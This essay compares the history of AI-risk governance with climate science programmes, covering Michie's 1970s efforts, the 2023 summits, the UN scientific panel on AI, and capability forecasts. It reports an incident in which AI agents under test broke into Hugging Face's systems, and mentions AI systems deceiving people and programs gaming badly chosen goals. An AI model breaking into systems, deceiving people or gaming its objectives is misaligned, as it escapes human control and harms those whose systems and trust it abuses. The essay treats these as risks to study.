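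The meeting at Villa Serbelloni could have become a Pugwash for AI. The Rockefeller Foundation provided the money and the villa, and the group was small and private. Michie argued for cooperation between East and West on "neutral soil", and raised social questions at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977, but he could not get a second meeting. Most of the AI researchers lost interest, whereas the Pugwash physicists kept coming back because they already knew that hydrogen bombs existed.

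The Human Genome Project supports the claim better. When American agencies began the project in 1990 to read all of human DNA, its leaders had no results yet, but they set aside about 3 per cent of the budget, later 5 per cent at the NIH, to study its ethical, legal and social effects. Three per cent of the budget for Britain's Alvey programme would have been £10.5 million. In the 1970s Michie had asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of the social effects of machine intelligence. A programme can therefore create a group of people whose job is to look for problems, but only if its leaders decide to pay them, and the planners of the 1980s AI programmes had other priorities.

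### Summits and panels since 2023

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Five months later 28 countries, including the United States and China, attended a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. That was faster than the biologists, who took seven months to get from their letter to the Asilomar conference.

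Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The Bletchley meeting also led to the International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

The UN General Assembly then created a permanent body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The UN chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs (UN, 2026). In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel told governments that they need evidence to govern AI but may have to act before that evidence is clear (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Charney's group had faced a similar problem in 1979, when it warned that the oceans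 could delay warming that was already unavoidable. The panel presented its findings the following week in Geneva at the Global Dialogue, a new UN meeting on AI governance. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University.

In September the panel published a brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions had come together outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Wiener had described much the same combination in 1959. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it finds that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents.

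Governments created an assessment body for AI without first running an international research programme. The IPCC was founded 31 years after the IGY began, while the UN resolution came less than two years after the Bletchley summit. This is strong evidence that a programme is not necessary for a hearing. It is not quite decisive, because the AI panel's founders could copy the IPCC, whose own founders had fewer examples to follow.

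The new panel also differs from the IPCC in that its members serve in a personal capacity, which makes it look more like the 1986 advisory group, though with a much firmer mandate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such bodies succeed when they balance scientific independence with political legitimacy, and lose authority otherwise.

AI companies have largely taken the place of a research programme. The UN panel brings together existing research, as the IPCC does, but much of the IPCC's evidence came from public weather services and laboratories. Private firms own the most advanced AI systems, and the incident in the September brief happened during one firm's own tests. Governments now have a way to hear warnings about AI, but they still depend heavily on the developers for evidence.

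### Distant dates, missing theory and doubt

A distant date does not by itself keep governments from listening. The White House requested the 1979 study in which Charney's group expected carbon dioxide to double in about fifty years, and 59 per cent of the computer scientists in Michie's poll expected human-level AI within fifty years. If the lack of a programme does not explain why governments did not listen before 2023, the common suggestion that human-level AI seemed too far away is not enough by itself to explain it.

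It does more harm when the date keeps moving away. Good's forecasts, which Muehlhauser collected, slipped by 16 years between 1962 and 1970. But recent forecasts have moved closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date in surveys of AI researchers fell from 2061 to 2047.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
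| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
| Good, 1962 | Machines able to take over the hardest scientific problems | 1978 |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 |
| Michie's 67 computer scientists, 1972 | Adult human intelligence | 27 per cent by 1992, 32 per cent from 1992 to 2022, 42 per cent later |
| AI researchers, survey published in 2018 | Human-level machine intelligence | Median of 2061 |
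| AI researchers, 2023 | Human-level machine intelligence | Median of 2047 |

An official who had followed Good's forecasts since 1962 would have had good reason to stop by the mid-1970s. The forecasters in Michie's poll did better. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of them had not yet been proved wrong. The 42 per cent who expected to wait until after 2022 now look the most accurate.

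Doubt within the field also mattered. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, considered whether machines might take over and concluded that the problem was remote and might never arise. Yet climate scientists in 1971 also disagreed about whether human activity was warming or cooling the Earth, and they still persuaded governments to pay for research that could settle the question.

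Climate scientists knew from theory what to measure, and AI researchers had no such theory. In 1973 Michie wrote that an objective basis for predicting the progress and social effects of machine intelligence was "lacking at present", and he offered opinions instead.

Of these causes, the lack of a theory and of a measured signal probably mattered most, because the other two largely followed from them. Forecast dates kept slipping because nobody could check them against a trend, and opinion stayed divided because no result could settle the disagreement. This fits Selman's account, in which researchers changed their minds when computer vision began to work and needed no new committee to persuade them.

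Doubt remains. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a Delphi study of 272 experts on how severe different risks could become and who should deal with them. Researchers can now disagree about degrees of risk with governments already paying attention.

### What could an AI programme have measured in 1967?

If governments had started an AI programme in 1967, the year the WMO and ICSU founded GARP, and had asked it for a record like Keeling's, chess would have been the natural thing to measure. Tournament players already had a numerical rating system, and according to an account Muehlhauser quotes, early researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would reveal the core of human thought. The number of components on a chip was also available, but it did not measure intelligence.

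The missing programme could have published a steady curve of computer chess ratings and forecast fairly well when a computer would pass the best human player. In 1967 a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology became the first to enter tournaments against people, and earned a rating of about 1,400, the level of a modest club player. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2,800. That is a rise of about 1,400 points in 30 years, or about 47 points a year.

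But when chess computers did overtake Kasparov, little else changed. Deep Blue could only play chess, and people had been wrong to believe that mastering the game would signal machine intelligence. Governments that had prepared for 1997 as the year of machine intelligence would have felt misled, and might have been slower to listen in 2023.

Michie's broader measure listed seven abilities that a working model of intelligence should have, among them making plans, recovering from mistakes, accepting new goals and learning general lessons from experience. The computer that guided Apollo to the Moon scored well on only one, because its programmers had prepared a routine for every likely situation. Walking to the tobacconist and back would have been harder for it than guiding Apollo. A programme could have scored the best systems on these abilities each year, which would have been a better measure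 than chess.

By 1973 each of the seven abilities existed in at least one experimental program, and some programs had most of them. Michie concluded that complete models "at the most primitive level" were not very far off. But learning by generalisation, the ability that researchers understood least, took about another forty years to work well. An official in 1973 who only counted the abilities would have thought the danger was close.

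The UN panel can now report a much more useful trend: the complexity of the tasks AI can handle is doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on many tasks, mostly in software, to find how long a task can take them before a model fails at it half the time.

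The annual growth is

growth in a year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months).

An AI measure that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 8. Carbon dioxide at Keeling's early stations rose by 0.72 ppm a year from about 313 ppm, or 0.23 per cent. Keeling therefore needed several years of careful readings and a way to remove seasonal variation to detect the rise, while the much steeper AI trends show up within months.

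This removes one of the main reasons for wanting a long programme. An international programme can protect a slow measurement through years when it seems to show nothing, but nobody needs that protection for a quantity that triples in a year. Nor could anyone have started the record in 1967, because the test requires a program that can attempt many different tasks, and each program of that time did only one kind of job. Like chess ratings, the new measure is also limited because it shows what AI can do but not what it will do. For that, the panel relied on other evidence, such as tests and incidents in which AI systems deceived people.

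### What a programme might have discovered

A good defence of the claim is that an AI programme could have produced evidence to send to governments, since research programmes exist to produce evidence. The IGY's planners had no carbon dioxide record in 1956 either, but they had money to spare for Keeling. An AI programme might have funded someone like Michie.

He is a plausible AI counterpart to Keeling. He wanted better forecasts, and in his article he relayed the Serbelloni group's proposals for auditing computer programs and researching how to understand complex systems. He then tried to organise further conferences for 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants. A standing programme would have had a budget and a calendar of meetings, so he would not have had to start again every year. It could also have repeated his poll, and a series of results from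 1972 to 2005 would have shown whether concern was growing or fading.

Some of the missing theory could also have been developed earlier, because testing Wiener's point about goals did not require an advanced machine. A laboratory in the 1960s could have given a checkers program a slightly wrong scoring rule, let it practise, and recorded how it learned to score points without winning. Researchers could have repeated this with each new kind of program. By 2009 the AAAI panel might have had decades of results on how machines exploit badly chosen goals, instead of having to recommend basic work on definitions.

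The reply has limits, though. Lord Balfour, a banker and the only person at the Serbelloni meeting from outside the field, told Michie that there "seemed rather little support" among the others for a longer study. Money would not have changed their opinion of its value. Most IGY planners doubted Keeling too, but he needed to convince only a few people with budgets, and the carbon dioxide level he wanted to measure was already rising. Michie would have been studying a danger that did not yet exist, in computer programs built by methods that researchers later largely abandoned.

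A programme would probably have made little difference to governments before about 2012. Results from a checkers program would have interested specialists, but a minister would have had no reason to act on them. Results would have become more valuable once neural networks began to work. Selman dates the change of mood among researchers to about 2014, some nine years before governments held their first summit in November 2023. A standing body that already had tests, definitions and a list of officials to call might have saved several of those years.
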